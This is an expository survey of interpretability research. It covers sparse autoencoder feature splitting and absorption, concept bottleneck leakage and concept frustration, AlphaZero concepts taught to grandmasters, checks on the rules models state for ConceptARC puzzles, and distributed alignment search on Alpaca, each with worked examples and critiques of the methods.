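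A written description can also seem to match a feature when it does not. One rule for the b feature scored an F1 of 0.93 on a small test sample but 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. The sample contained equal numbers of tokens from each group, so a rule could be too broad and still score well.

### Feature splitting and absorption

Two known problems with SAEs contribute to these mismatches. The first is feature splitting, which occurs when a larger SAE replaces one broad feature with many narrow ones. Zhang and colleagues took the feature for each letter in an SAE with about 4,000 features and looked for its fragments in one with about 65,000, with the same number of features active at a time. They typically found 579 fragments per letter, which together covered three-quarters of the original feature's tokens. Someone who looked for a single "s" feature in the larger SAE would find only part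 of the concept.

In feature absorption, a general feature fails to activate on some inputs it should cover because a more specific feature is active instead. The sparsity penalty rewards this because the SAE uses one feature rather than two. One of the smaller SAEs had a feature for s near the start of a token. It missed 682 test tokens that start with s, and on 306 of those, including "stal" and "stasis", a feature for the letters "st" activated instead. In the table above, the equivalent would be feature 1 failing to activate for "star" and "stem" because feature 2 was active.

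Absorption seems to happen where two of the model's concepts overlap, although researchers usually describe it as a narrow concept taking over part of the broad one that contains it. It looks like a broken hierarchy only to someone who expects "st" to be a kind of "s". The "st" feature was also active on "RestController", and only 56% of its tokens started with s. Across all the SAEs, Zhang and colleagues found 7,067 absorbing features, and none lay entirely inside the general feature it replaced.

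Allowing more features to be active on each token reduces absorption but makes the general features less specific to their letters. In the 65,000-feature Top-K SAE, where k is the number of features active per token, a letter's general feature was active on 41% of the tokens that activated a narrower one when k was 40, on 91% when k was 160, and on 99% when k was 640. At k = 640, however, the general feature for one letter was active on at least half the tokens for each of about nine letters.

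### SAEs designed to learn hierarchies

Several research groups have designed SAEs that encourage features to form a hierarchy from general to specific. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) compared five of these designs with a standard Top-K SAE, training all six on activations from three image models. One design came with its own hierarchy. For the others, they built a graph that linked a specific feature (the child) to a general one (the parent) if the parent was usually active when the child was.

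A good hierarchy, in their view, has interpretable features, children that are more specific than their parents, and siblings that resemble each other. The strengths of the features should also fit these relations. If "tennis racket" is active, "tennis" should be too, usually at least as strongly. Two of the measures are

implication = P(parent active | child active)

dominance = P(parent's strength ≥ child's strength | both active)

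The first is partly built into the graph, which links features by the same probability, so the second is more informative.

With activations from the image-text model CLIP, the standard SAE produced a graph of 2,120 features, of which only about 80 were on the third level or deeper. A "Matryoshka" SAE, which is trained to reconstruct each activation several times with different numbers of active features, did much better, with 1,147 of its 3,341 features at those depths. It grouped birds together and divided chickens into roosters, hens and eggs, but it also put angels with the birds. It also grouped swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards tables, probably because CLIP learned from captions that use "pool" for all of them.

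Absorption remained a problem for every design. Even when parent and child features were both active, the parent tended to activate more weakly as the child activated more strongly, which Grandien and colleagues call soft absorption. In the design with a built-in hierarchy, features activated together as intended, but the children's meanings were often no more specific than the parents'.

Grandien and colleagues had no direct human judgements of these hierarchies. They estimated how specific a feature was with the monosemanticity score, which uses an image model to measure how similar the pictures that activate the feature are. They did check their measures of the graph's structure against ImageNet's class hierarchy.

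### Tests with annotated and edited pictures

Human labels for individual pictures offer a more direct comparison. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) used bird photographs that people had labelled with attributes such as belly pattern, and everyday scenes labelled with the objects in them. For each attribute, a search picked the feature that best matched the labels, then added up to two more to cover pictures that the features already chosen had missed. The attribute counted as present if any of the chosen features was active. The group always matched the labels better than a single feature did.

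Klotz and colleagues justify grouping features with the example of "striped belly", which an SAE might split into one feature for stripes and another for bellies. Their rule does not suit this example well, because a picture with either stripes or a belly would count as a match, whereas a striped belly needs both. Zhang and colleagues combine features by requiring all of them, which suits this example but not a letter whose tokens are divided among hundreds of features.

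A feature may also match a label because of something that often appears alongside the attribute. To check for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to change one attribute of a picture, such as a belly from solid to striped, or to remove one object. They discarded failed edits by hand. The features matched to the new attribute should switch on and those matched to the old one should switch off, so the score is

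score = Δ_add − Δ_rem

where each Δ is the average change in whether any matched feature is active. If the "striped" features became active in a net 60% of pairs and the "solid" features became inactive in a net 50%, the score would be 0.6 − (−0.5) = 1.1, out of a possible 2.

The SAEs had between 128 and 4,096 features. For Top-K SAEs on birds, the match with human labels improved up to 2,048 features, but the score on edited pictures peaked early and then fell sharply. On everyday scenes, the two scores eventually diverged in a similar way for most types of SAE. A larger SAE gives the search more features to choose from, including ones that match the labels for the wrong reason. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes, and their results are a reason not to trust a match until it has been tested by changing the concept.

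They also ran their measures on an SAE with random weights. Both of their scores clearly dropped, but the average monosemanticity score hardly changed, so that score is weak evidence that features match human concepts. Grandien and colleagues' results may still hold, because they used the score to compare features within an SAE rather than to rate whole SAEs.

### Whether SAEs are worth using

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) only approximates the activations it reconstructs. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that replacing one layer's activations with an SAE's approximation usually made a language model predict text as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Leo Gao, who has developed SAEs, largely agreed but replied that it also matters how well people can explain the features.

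In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that classifiers built on SAE features did worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' messages, especially on kinds of messages absent from the training data. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority. Later results were similar. A linear classifier on the original activations scored an F1 of about 0.998 on Zhang and colleagues' photographs, compared with 0.897 for the best combination of SAE features, though the linear classifier was scored on its own training data. In Klotz and colleagues' study, every SAE did worse than probes.

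These tests favour probes because the researchers already had labelled examples. A poor detection score is only weak evidence about how well an SAE can help researchers find concepts that nobody thought to label.

A different objection is that researchers never needed SAEs. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that people can read most neurons directly. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find some of the best-known polysemantic neurons, including one in the image network InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers took such neurons as evidence of superposition and turned to SAEs to separate the concepts.

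Cammarata now thinks this was a misreading. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, the new interpretation is that the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape common to cats and cars. Other neurons also start to detect related things during training. One that detected the letter pair "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain that pair.

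Zhang and colleagues point out that whether a neuron is polysemantic depends on which human concepts it is compared with. The InceptionV1 neuron looks polysemantic when compared with a list containing "cat" and "car", but may not if the list also includes the V shape. However, with enough effort, someone can find a name for almost any mixture. The V-shape explanation would be convincing if the neuron responded to other things with that shape, and not to cats or cars photographed so that the shape is hidden.

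Cammarata also reports that almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but that 99–100% were after changes to the network's design that kept its size and training data the same. In the language model Qwen3-32B, preliminary checks suggested that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive or negative activations, taken separately) have one main job, and that only 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata warns that these percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job.

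The summary of the MIT Technology Review report also gives three sceptical replies. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said the work was interesting but did not greatly change the overall picture. On the other side, there is also older evidence from InceptionV1 itself, where *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used SAEs to find curve detectors that were not apparent from single neurons.

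Readable neurons would be less useful if every output depended on a huge number of them. Goodfire's technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), argues that only a few matter at a time. Keeping just 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the parts of a model chosen for each token raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on error to 23 models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the number per token rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. Even if every neuron had a clear label, an explanation of each token would therefore be very long.

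A neuron's meaning also depends on whether one looks at its inputs or its effects. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron that is active for questions about a password-cracking tool and about the author of a Gospel. The neuron is polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but in both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John", since the tool is called John the Ripper. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Zhang and colleagues' sets contain only inputs, so their method would miss what the two uses have in common.

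Probes have a practical advantage over neurons as well as over SAE features. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by their inputs and effects and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

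## Finding concepts missing from the human list

A comparison with human concepts can miss something important if the list of concepts is too short. Barez and colleagues note that researchers have mostly studied concepts people readily understand, and have done little to identify others that matter to a model's computation. Gaps in a list are easiest to study in a concept bottleneck model (CBM), a network that must first predict named concepts and then compute its answer from them. Koh and colleagues introduced this design in 2020.

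The first part of a CBM turns an input into a score for each concept on the list. The second part predicts the answer from these scores, usually by multiplying each one by a weight and adding the results. A bird classifier, for example, might score a photograph for "black wings" and "medium-sized", then use the scores to name the species. Training commonly minimises

error in the answer + λ × error in the concepts

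where λ sets how much the concepts matter.

People can also correct the concepts while the model is in use. If a radiologist sees a bone spur that the model missed, she can set the bone spur score to 1, and the second part recalculates the answer. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) treats this as a test of the model's reasoning. If the model uses the concepts as experts do, its answers should improve as people supply more correct values.

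### Leakage

A concept score leaks when it carries information about the answer that the concept does not contain. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts a celebrity's gender from attributes such as "young". Its score for "young" might also depend on whether a basketball team's name appears in the photograph. Suppose a young person scores 0.80 without the team name and 0.95 with it. Both scores correctly indicate "young", but the part of the model that predicts gender can use the higher score as evidence for "male".

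To measure leakage, Debole and colleagues sort the concepts from least to most correlated with the answer. They train a simple classifier to predict the answer from the first concept, then from the first two, and so on. They do this once with the true concept values and once with the model's scores, and call the difference in F1 the gap. The leakage score is

LEAK = average of max(gap, 0) / (1 − average F1 with the true values)

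If the average F1 is 0.6 with the true values and every gap is 0.2, the score is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. A CBM trained on human concept labels scored 0.41 on celebrity faces, 0.18 on computer-generated shapes and 0.10 on birds. Developers often save money by having an image-text model label the concepts instead. One CBM trained on such labels scored 0.92 on the faces. It predicted gender with an F1 of 0.98, although its concepts were much less accurate than those of the CBM trained on human labels.

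Another way to measure leakage is to compare amounts of information. A concept leaks if

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where I is the information that one quantity gives about another, Ĉ is the model's score, C is the concept's true value and Y is the answer. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, introduced one score for this kind of leakage and another for information that concepts carry about each other. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports both scores for four designs, with one training run each. A standard CBM scored 0.052 and 0.012, and the leakiest design 0.108 and 0.041. The lowest scores, 0.002 and 0, came from a design that predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. Low leakage is therefore not enough to show that a model reasons with the concepts on its list.

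*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a simpler check, which is to retrain a model after shuffling the concept labels between images. The shuffled labels are unrelated to the images, so if the model still predicts the answers well, its concept scores must carry other information.

Rounding every score to 0 or 1 removes the difference between 0.80 and 0.95, but it doesn't guarantee that a concept means what its name suggests. A score for "has stripes" might depend on the background. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a model that matches parts of each image to learned example pictures. The model then looks up the concepts for those examples in a table, so "red" means "looks like one of the examples marked red". A person can inspect the table and relabel or delete a misleading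 example.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers are wrong to treat all leakage as a fault. Suppose a list of animal concepts omits "scales". A model that uses only the listed concepts will have trouble recognising reptiles, while one that leaks can still pass on the missing information. A list is complete only if

I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0

which means that the input X reveals almost nothing more about the answer once the concepts are known. Few real lists meet this condition. In his view, leakage is acceptable if the model still answers correctly when people supply all the listed concepts.

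That standard is reasonable for a model that must be both accurate and correctable. But for an audit, it matters whether the extra information is about scales or basketball teams, and a leakage score does not distinguish between them.

### Concept frustration

In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) look for concepts whose absence makes the known ones seem to contradict each other. They imagine a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by distance to the North Pole and distance to the South Pole. The traveller expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks, and lacks the concept of depth needed to explain why diving into the ocean shortens both. They borrow the word "frustration" from physics, where the pairwise interactions among three neighbouring magnetic spins cannot always be satisfied at once.

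To detect frustration, they train three models on the same activations. A CBM provides a direction q for each known concept, and a sparse autoencoder provides unnamed directions d. An ordinary classifier predicts the answer without any concepts, which shows how much each direction matters to the task. They then compare directions with

⟨q, d⟩ = average of p(1 − p)(g · q)(g · d)

Here p is the classifier's probability for "yes", and g is the gradient of its score before conversion to a probability, so g · q is the rate at which the score changes along q, as in TCAV. Weighting by p(1 − p) gives a measure based on Fisher information, which here describes how sensitive the classifier's probabilities are to small changes in the activation. The weight is largest when p is 0.5 and close to zero when p is near 0 or 1. Parisini and colleagues average over inputs with p between 0.2 and 0.8, then divide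 by the directions' lengths under the same measure to get a similarity between −1 and 1.

Two known concepts and an unnamed direction are frustrated if

sign of sim(q₁, q₂) ≠ sign of sim(q₁, d) × sim(q₂, d)

Suppose the traveller's two distances have a similarity of −0.2, and an unnamed direction has similarities of −0.7 and −0.5 with them. The product of the unnamed direction's two similarities is +0.35, so one would expect the distances to have a positive similarity too. Their similarity is negative, and this conflict in sign makes the triplet frustrated. The frustration score for a pair of known concepts is the size of the largest conflicting product, which is 0.35 here if no other direction gives a larger one. This is high because the score always stays below 0.5, since three directions cannot all point strongly away from each other.

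The method works only if the classifier's gradient varies between inputs. The fruit classifier's gradient is (1, 3) everywhere, so any similarity calculated this way would be 1 or −1, and the signs would never conflict.

Parisini and colleagues simulated the traveller's task 50 times on a round Earth and 50 times on a flat one, where depth does not affect distances. The task-weighted score was higher on the round Earth (p = 0.0054). A score based on ordinary Euclidean similarity, which ignores the task, did not differ reliably between the two (p = 0.118). The researchers tried five ranges for the classifier's probability and kept the one with the strongest effect, although the effect had the same direction in all five.

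The simulation also differs from the thought experiment. It draws depths evenly from the surface to the centre, and both distances shrink as depth increases. By the study's formulas, the two distances then have a weak positive correlation of about 0.14 across the whole round Earth. Only among points at similar depths does one distance tend to increase as the other decreases. This makes it less clear that the score rose for the reason the researchers give.

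They also derived how well a CBM can do without the missing concepts, assuming that the concepts follow a bell curve and affect the answer linearly:

best accuracy = 1/2 + (1/π) arctan √(signal / remainder)

The signal is the variation in the answer's underlying score that the known concepts can predict, and the remainder is the variation they cannot. Accuracy is 75% when the signal and remainder are equal, and 83% when the signal is three times as large as the remainder. A missing concept can reduce the signal by pushing the answer the opposite way from the known concepts it is correlated with, an effect called frustration. In 600 simulated datasets, frustration made concept bottleneck models (CBMs) less accurate, while ordinary classifiers did about as well as when the missing concepts reinforced the known ones.

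Two tests used real data. The language test was to detect sarcasm in 28,000 headlines using three concepts, which were positive sentiment, negative sentiment and sentiment intensity. The vision test was to tell gulls from terns in 887 photographs using white upperparts, a gull-like shape and a solid wing pattern. In each test, one CBM learned only the first two concepts and another learned all three. The task-weighted frustration between the first two was lower in the CBM that learned all three (p = 0.0488 in both tests), while the Euclidean score did not differ.

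This evidence is modest because both p-values are just below the usual threshold of 0.05, and the results come from ten training runs that shared most of their data. The researchers also chose concepts they already knew to be in conflict and then hid one. A stronger test would check whether someone could identify the hidden concept from the most frustrating unnamed direction.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

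Depth and emotional intensity are familiar ideas that someone left off a list. A system that outperforms people may also have concepts that no person has, and these may be better than the human ones. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system, became stronger than any human chess player by playing against itself, without learning from human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for new concepts in AlphaZero's activations and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all of whom had held world championship titles.

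AlphaZero combines a network with a search through possible continuations. The researchers took two versions of AlphaZero whose chess ratings differed by 75 points, a large gap at that level of play, and chose positions where the two disagreed about the best move. They compared the continuation that the search preferred with those it rejected, and looked for a direction v such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

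where z⁺ is an activation from the preferred continuation and z⁻ one from a rejected continuation. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality. Of the directions that met these conditions, they took the one whose numbers had the smallest total size, so that most would be zero. As printed, the conditions also allow a direction made up entirely of zeros, so a working version presumably requires some minimum difference.

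This procedure produces many directions, including known ideas and patterns that apply to only one position. To test whether a concept was teachable, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final one on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. If the concept is useful, this training should help more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.

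To test for novelty, the researchers recorded AlphaZero's activations on 17,184 positions from its own games and the same number from human games. They kept a concept only if directions from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it more accurately than directions from human games, which removed another 27.1%. Both sets of activations came from AlphaZero, so the test shows that human games express a concept less well, but some human players may still know it.

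Each grandmaster then tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. A puzzle counted as solved if the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
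| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters solved 25% of the puzzles before seeing AlphaZero's analysis and 47% afterwards. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero instead used the bishop to provoke a pawn move and then retreated to the same square. The pawn's advance weakened the opponent's king, which later made it worthwhile for AlphaZero to give up its queen for a knight and a bishop. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for the concept before seeing the analysis and two of four afterwards.

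Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but these counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than reported. The researchers acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. A control group of grandmasters who studied other AlphaZero positions would have helped to test this, but the researchers used such a control only for the network.

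*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, describes one of the failures. The concept involved gaining space on the board despite having fewer pieces or pawns. A grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move before the training, then rejected AlphaZero's move in a later puzzle on the same concept. In the final round, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but played a different one, perhaps because they trusted familiar strategies more.

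### New words for machine concepts

Schut and colleagues could describe the bishop concept only roughly, and they point out that any description in existing words will make a new concept seem like old ones. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose inventing new words for such concepts. If researchers label part of a network "sentiment", people will tend to assume it matches their own idea of sentiment, whereas an unfamiliar word would remind them to check. They argue that a short new word is also better than a long description in ordinary words because it is easier to combine with other words, as "house" is in "houseboat".

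Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, added a new word to the vocabulary of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google language model. They trained only the list of numbers representing that word, until using the word in a prompt produced the intended kind of answer, such as a single sentence. They then asked the model what the word meant and tested its description by replacing the word with that description in the prompt.

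For seven properties, including flattery and wrong answers, the new words closed an average of 92% of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the training examples. The model's own descriptions closed 83% but were not always reliable. For answers that used "like" very often, the description closed only 32% of the gap, while the new word closed all of it.

When the researchers asked the model for synonyms of the new word for single-sentence answers, it suggested "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut the model's average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also cut the median for a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to four. Few people would understand "lack" as a request to be brief, so a familiar word in a model's explanation may not mean what a reader assumes. However, the researchers chose all seven properties themselves, so the experiment does not show that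 new words can reveal unknown concepts.

Using a language model to name concepts creates a similar risk on a larger scale. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a library of more than 33,000 concepts with names written by a language model, which might give fluent names to patterns that people would not recognise. One check is to find the words that are unusually common in passages with a given concept:

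lift = P(word | concept) / P(word)

A word that makes up 2% of those passages but 0.1% of all text has a lift of 20. If the name is meaningful, someone who sees only the highest-lift words should be able to identify the concept.

### Whether human concepts have counterparts in a model

The opposite problem occurs when people have a concept that the model lacks. The ontology identification problem is to find what corresponds to a human concept in a model whose ontology, the set of categories it uses to describe the world, may be quite different from ours. For example, a model that predicted how the air in a room behaves by tracking every molecule might have nothing that stands for "warm". Physicists could translate "warm" into the model's terms because temperature reflects the average energy of the molecules' motion, but nobody can write such a formula for "healthy" or "honest".

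A translator trained on cases that people have labelled could learn to output the model's conclusions about a patient's health, or it could learn to predict what a doctor would say. Both could match the labels, but they would differ when the doctor is mistaken, which is when people most need the model's conclusions. More labels of the same kind would not help, since they would contain the same mistakes.

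Alignment researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis holds that many different systems will arrive at the same categories if they learn about the same world, which suggests that human concepts will usually have counterparts in AI models. The argument is that distant parts of the world affect each other mainly through a small amount of summary information. For example, the temperature and pressure of a gas in a container matter to things outside it, but the exact positions of its molecules hardly do. Any learner with limited memory, whether a brain or a neural network, therefore benefits from tracking the temperature rather than the individual molecules.

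AlphaZero provides some support for this hypothesis. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes could predict many human chess concepts from its activations, although it had never seen a human game and nothing in its training rewarded human-like play. Similar findings in language models are weaker evidence, because those models could have learned human categories from human writing. But AlphaZero and human players have the same board, rules and goal, so their agreement is weaker evidence about more open settings.

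Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as machines surpass people, contrary to a related view that it will close as models grow. They accept that the gap seemed to narrow while machines were approaching human ability. They also note that people still cannot explain why changing one meaningless word in a prompt sometimes drastically changes a model's response.

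A model that shares human concepts may still use them differently. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero differs from grandmasters partly in how it weighs and combines the concepts they share. For example, it puts less emphasis on the value of the pieces and switches more readily between the two sides of the board.

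## Testing whether a model follows the intended rule

When the intended rule for a task is short enough to write down, researchers have two ways to check whether a model follows it. They can ask the model to state its rule and grade the answer, or they can draw the intended rule as a diagram and test whether the model's activations behave as the diagram predicts.

### Grid puzzles with stated rules

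*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) compares models with people on ConceptARC, a set of puzzles made of small coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after some change, and the solver must work out the change and apply it to a new grid. The set covers 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside", with 30 test grids for each.

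The models were OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all from 2025. In the main condition, they received each grid as rows of digits, with a different digit for each colour. The human answers came from an earlier study in which online participants saw the grids as pictures. Models and people also wrote down the rules they used, and Beger and colleagues sorted these into three groups. A "correct-intended" rule fits the examples and uses the concept the puzzle's designers had in mind. A "correct-unintended" rule fits the examples without using that concept, and an "incorrect" rule does not fit them.

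The intended rule for one puzzle is to remove the top and bottom objects, and Claude stated this rule. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, then by the digit for their colour, and remove the first two. Gemini's rule fitted every example but gave the wrong answer for the new grid. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude listed the colours that appeared least often and chose the one with the second-lowest digit, which happened to be the right answer.

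The table shows the rules behind correct answers, from runs in which the models could also use the programming language Python.

| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Not classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76% | 73% | 21% | 6% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 72% | 20% | 8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 80% | 10% | 9% | 1% |
| People | 73% | 74% | 3% | 4% | 19% |

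Of the human rules that the researchers could classify, 91% were intended. The model o3 was slightly more accurate than people, but 27% of its correct answers were based on unintended or incorrect rules.

The models were also less accurate when they stated unintended rules. The published percentages imply that o3 produced the right grid about 96% of the time when it stated an intended rule and 55% of the time when it stated an unintended one. The gap was about as large for the other two models. Some of it may be due to puzzle difficulty, since a hard puzzle could lead to both an unintended rule and a wrong grid.

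The comparison with people is imperfect because people never saw the digits, so they could not have sorted colours by them, and the earlier study collected no rules for wrong answers. Grading also takes judgement, and four graders who each classified the same 192 rules agreed with one another 85% of the time on average. When the researchers ran each model three times on 48 test grids, its rule stayed in the same category for only a little over half of the grids, although the overall share of rules in each category hardly changed. The percentages therefore describe a model's general tendency better than its method for any one puzzle.

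When the models saw pictures instead of digits, however, accuracy understated how often they found the intended rule. o3 stated an intended rule for 40% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29%. For Gemini, the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. The models often misjudged the size of a grid or the position of an object, so they could find the right rule but fail to apply it correctly.

All of this depends on whether the stated rules accurately describe how the models reached their answers. Beger and colleagues checked whether each output grid followed the rule that came with it, and found that it did in over 90% of the cases they examined, for every model and both formats. The rules were therefore probably related to the answers. But the check would not detect a model that found an answer in one way and then described a different rule that gives the same grid.

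### Results from newer models

Beger and colleagues tested whether one newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, depended on the digits, though they did not grade any newer model's rules. They gave it puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, the benchmark that inspired ConceptARC, and replaced each digit with a symbol such as "?" or "&". Accuracy fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. The intended rules are the same whichever symbols are used, so the model relied on the usual format. It may have been using numerical shortcuts, or it may just have been worse at reading unfamiliar symbols.

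In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) created 1,600 new puzzles, each with ten test grids, on the same 16 concepts. A rule that works by coincidence is less likely to succeed on all ten grids. They tested models whose weights anyone can download, which are generally weaker than the leading commercial ones. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right, but every model solved all ten grids on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. A single wrong cell makes a grid incorrect, so some of these failures may be slips in applying the right rule.

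The models' activations grouped the puzzles more by what happens to the objects, such as recolouring, removing or moving them, than by concepts such as "inside and outside". A person who sorted the puzzles by concept agreed with the intended labels 97% of the time. The models' grouping therefore differs from the human one, but this doesn't show that they solve the puzzles by the wrong rule. A solver needs to know both which objects to change and how to change them, and the activations may reflect the second more strongly.

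### Rules as causal diagrams

Researchers can test more directly whether a model follows the rule by changing its activations and observing the effect on its answer. They first draw the rule as a causal diagram, in which arrows lead from the input through one or more intermediate values to the answer. The diagram is a causal abstraction of the network if changing an intermediate value in the diagram always has the same effect on the answer as making the corresponding change in the network.

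Wu, Geiger and colleagues tried this in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) with a question about prices. The model had to answer yes if a price fell within a given range and no otherwise. One obvious rule is to make two checks, whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper bound, and to answer yes if both succeed. For a price of $3.50 and a range of $1.30 to $8.55, both checks succeed, so the answer is yes.

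In an interchange intervention, researchers run the network on two questions, copy part of an activation from the first run into the second, and let the second run finish. If they think they have found where the network stores the result of the lower check, they can replace that part of the activation for the $3.50 question with the same part from another question.

| Question that supplies the lower check | Above lower bound | Below upper bound | Its own answer | Predicted answer to the $3.50 question after the swap |
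|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00, range $4.00 to $8.00 | no | yes | no | no |
| $9.50, range $2.00 to $6.00 | yes | no | no | yes |

Both of these questions have the answer "no", but only the swap from the first should change the answer to the $3.50 question. If the researchers had found a part of the activation that stored the final answer instead of the result of the lower check, both swaps would produce "no".

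Other rules can give the same answers as the two-check rule. A model might find the middle of the range and say yes if the price is no more than half the range's width away. For a price of $4.00 and a range of $3.50 to $8.50, the mid-point is $6.00 and half the width is $2.50. The price is $2.00 from the mid-point, so the answer is yes. The two rules agree on every ordinary question, so researchers cannot tell them apart without intervening. They could, for example, replace the mid-point with $7.00, the mid-point from a question about $5.00 to $9.00. Under the mid-point rule, the price would then be $3.00 away and the answer would change to no.

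The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

IIA = swaps after which the network gives the diagram's answer / all swaps tested

### Distributed alignment search

A network is unlikely to store the lower check in a single neuron. Distributed alignment search (DAS) therefore looks for a direction, or a set of directions, that carries it. It rotates the activation space so that these directions become separate coordinates, swaps those coordinates, and rotates back:

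h′ = R⁻¹[(1 − m) ∘ R h_base + m ∘ R h_source]

Here h_base is the activation that receives the new value, h_source is the one that supplies it, and R is the rotation. The list m has a 1 for each coordinate to swap and a 0 for the others, and ∘ multiplies matching entries.

In the fruit classifier, one can rotate the axes to run along (1, 3), the direction that determines the output, and (3, −1), the direction for roundness. Copying the red apple's first coordinate into the ordinary lemon changes the lemon's activation from (1, 2) to (1.8, 4.4). The classifier's total rises from 7 to 15, and the output becomes "apple". Copying the second coordinate instead gives (5.2, 0.6), which leaves the total at 7 and the output at "lemon". The classifier therefore passes the test for a rule based on redness and, on these axes, fails the test for one based on roundness.

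Researchers do not know the right rotation for a real network in advance, so DAS finds one by training R to make the network's answers after each swap match the diagram's predictions. As *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) explains, the network and the diagram stay fixed while training adjusts the alignment between them.

### The Alpaca experiment

Wu and colleagues applied this method to Alpaca, a version of Meta's LLaMA model with 7 billion weights that was trained to follow instructions. Alpaca is small by current standards but much larger than the networks in earlier studies of this kind. The original DAS required researchers to choose how many coordinates to swap, but Wu and colleagues' version, Boundless DAS, learned the number during training. Alpaca answered 85% of the price questions correctly. The researchers tested four diagrams, and the table gives the highest IIA for each one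 across all the layers and words they examined.

| Value in the diagram | Highest IIA | Approximate IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Lower check only | 90% | 50% |
| Lower and upper checks | 86% | 50% |
| Mid-point of the range | 70% | 60% |
| The range as a single value | 72% | 60% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that Alpaca compared the price with the two bounds, as a person might. The first two diagrams are compatible, because the first leaves the check against the upper bound inside the final step. The low scores for the other two are weaker evidence, because DAS might have missed a mid-point that the network encodes in a way no rotation can separate. Alpaca might also use a rule that none of the diagrams shows.

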